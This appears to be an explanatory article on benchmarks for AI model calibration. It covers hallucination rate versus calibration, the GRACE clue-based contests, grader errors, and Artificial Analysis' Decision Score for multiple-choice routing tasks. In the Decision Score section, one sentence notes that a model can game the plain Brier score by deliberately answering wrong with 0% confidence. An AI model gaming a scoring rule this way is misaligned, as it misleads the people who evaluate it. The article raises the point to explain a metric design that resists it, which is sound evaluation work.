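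The hallucination rate doesn't use the model's confidence and leaves out every right answer, so it is not a calibration error, although Jackson and colleagues say that the benchmark measures "knowledge calibration". Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence each and gets 900 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it never declined. Another model declines 990 questions, answers the other ten with 99% confidence and gets five right. Its hallucination rate is only 0.5%, although its confidence on those ten is 49 points too high.

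The rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 600 questions right and 100 wrong and declines 300, for a rate of 25%. If it then learns the answers to 200 of the questions it used to decline, it still gets 100 wrong, but its rate doubles to 50%. This may partly explain why some very knowledgeable models have high rates.

The net score is easier to interpret because it rewards a right answer as much as it penalizes a wrong one, so a model maximizing its score should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A model built for medical advice should decline far more often than that.

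### Clues that get easier

*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) tests confidence on open questions and allows a comparison with people. Each question is a series of clues to one answer, starting with the hardest. A question about Marie Curie, for instance, might begin with an obscure detail of her early life and end with her discovery of radium. Competitors try to give the right answer as early as possible.

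A well-calibrated competitor should start with low confidence and become surer as the clues get easier. Unlike a set of separate questions, this format lets the tester see at which clue the competitor's confidence exceeds what the evidence supports. Answering early is also risky, so the timing of an answer shows how a competitor acts on its confidence.

For GRACE, Sung and colleagues held live contests between people and models and collected 1,749 records of timing, accuracy and confidence. The people were less accurate than the models but generally better calibrated. This result may overstate how well calibrated people in general are, because those who enter quiz contests have probably practiced judging when to answer. The models are also old by now, so the contests would need repeating to show whether people are still better calibrated.

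### When multiple choice is the better test

Grading errors on open questions can be as bad as a faulty answer key. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the firm's methods, lists a simple text pattern for extracting multiple-choice answers, but a separate language model for judging whether written answers match the reference. Such judges make mistakes. Chhikara found that smaller models often misjudged answers, and the automatic grader in Terven and colleagues' study marked many right answers wrong. This makes the tested model look overconfident, just as a wrong key does. A large calibration error on open questions may therefore come partly from the grader.

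Multiple choice also makes it easier to change one part of a question at a time. A tester can move the right option from A to D, swap one distractor for another, or remove the right answer, and leave the rest unchanged. Artificial Analysis now uses ten wordings of the "I don't know" option in its multiple-choice tests, so a model's reaction to one particular phrase has less effect on the results. Open questions are harder to vary without changing their difficulty.

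Some real tasks do have a fixed list of answers. OpenAI's *Decisions*, a guide to one of its products for software developers, lists "select from fixed options" as one of three main uses. A company might, for example, use a model to send each customer's message to its billing, technical or accounts team. A multiple-choice test with real messages directly measures how well the model does this task.

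Artificial Analysis designed its Decision Score for such uses. If the model gives its chosen option a probability p, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for a question is

$$50 \times \bigl(1 + c - (p-c)^2\bigr)$$

A right answer at 90% confidence scores 99.5, a wrong one at 90% scores 9.5, and a wrong one at 30% scores 45.5. The average score over a test is 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score). A model can game the plain Brier score by deliberately answering wrong with 0% confidence, but here such an answer scores only 50, less than any right answer with confidence above zero.

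The choice of metric can change which model looks best. On a test with 1,500 documents, Clef got all 15 answers right for 36% of the documents, compared with 24% for Celeris-1.1 Decision. But Celeris had the better Brier score (0.15 against 0.27, where lower is better), so both had a Decision Score of 54.5. A company that checks low-confidence results by hand could reasonably choose either one.

Even when a model's job is to choose from a list, such as routing customer messages to teams, a company's test should include messages that fit none of the options, in about the proportion that its customers send them. The right team for a complaint about a delivery driver, for example, may not be on the list, and a model that has only seen questions with a valid option may send the complaint to billing with high confidence.
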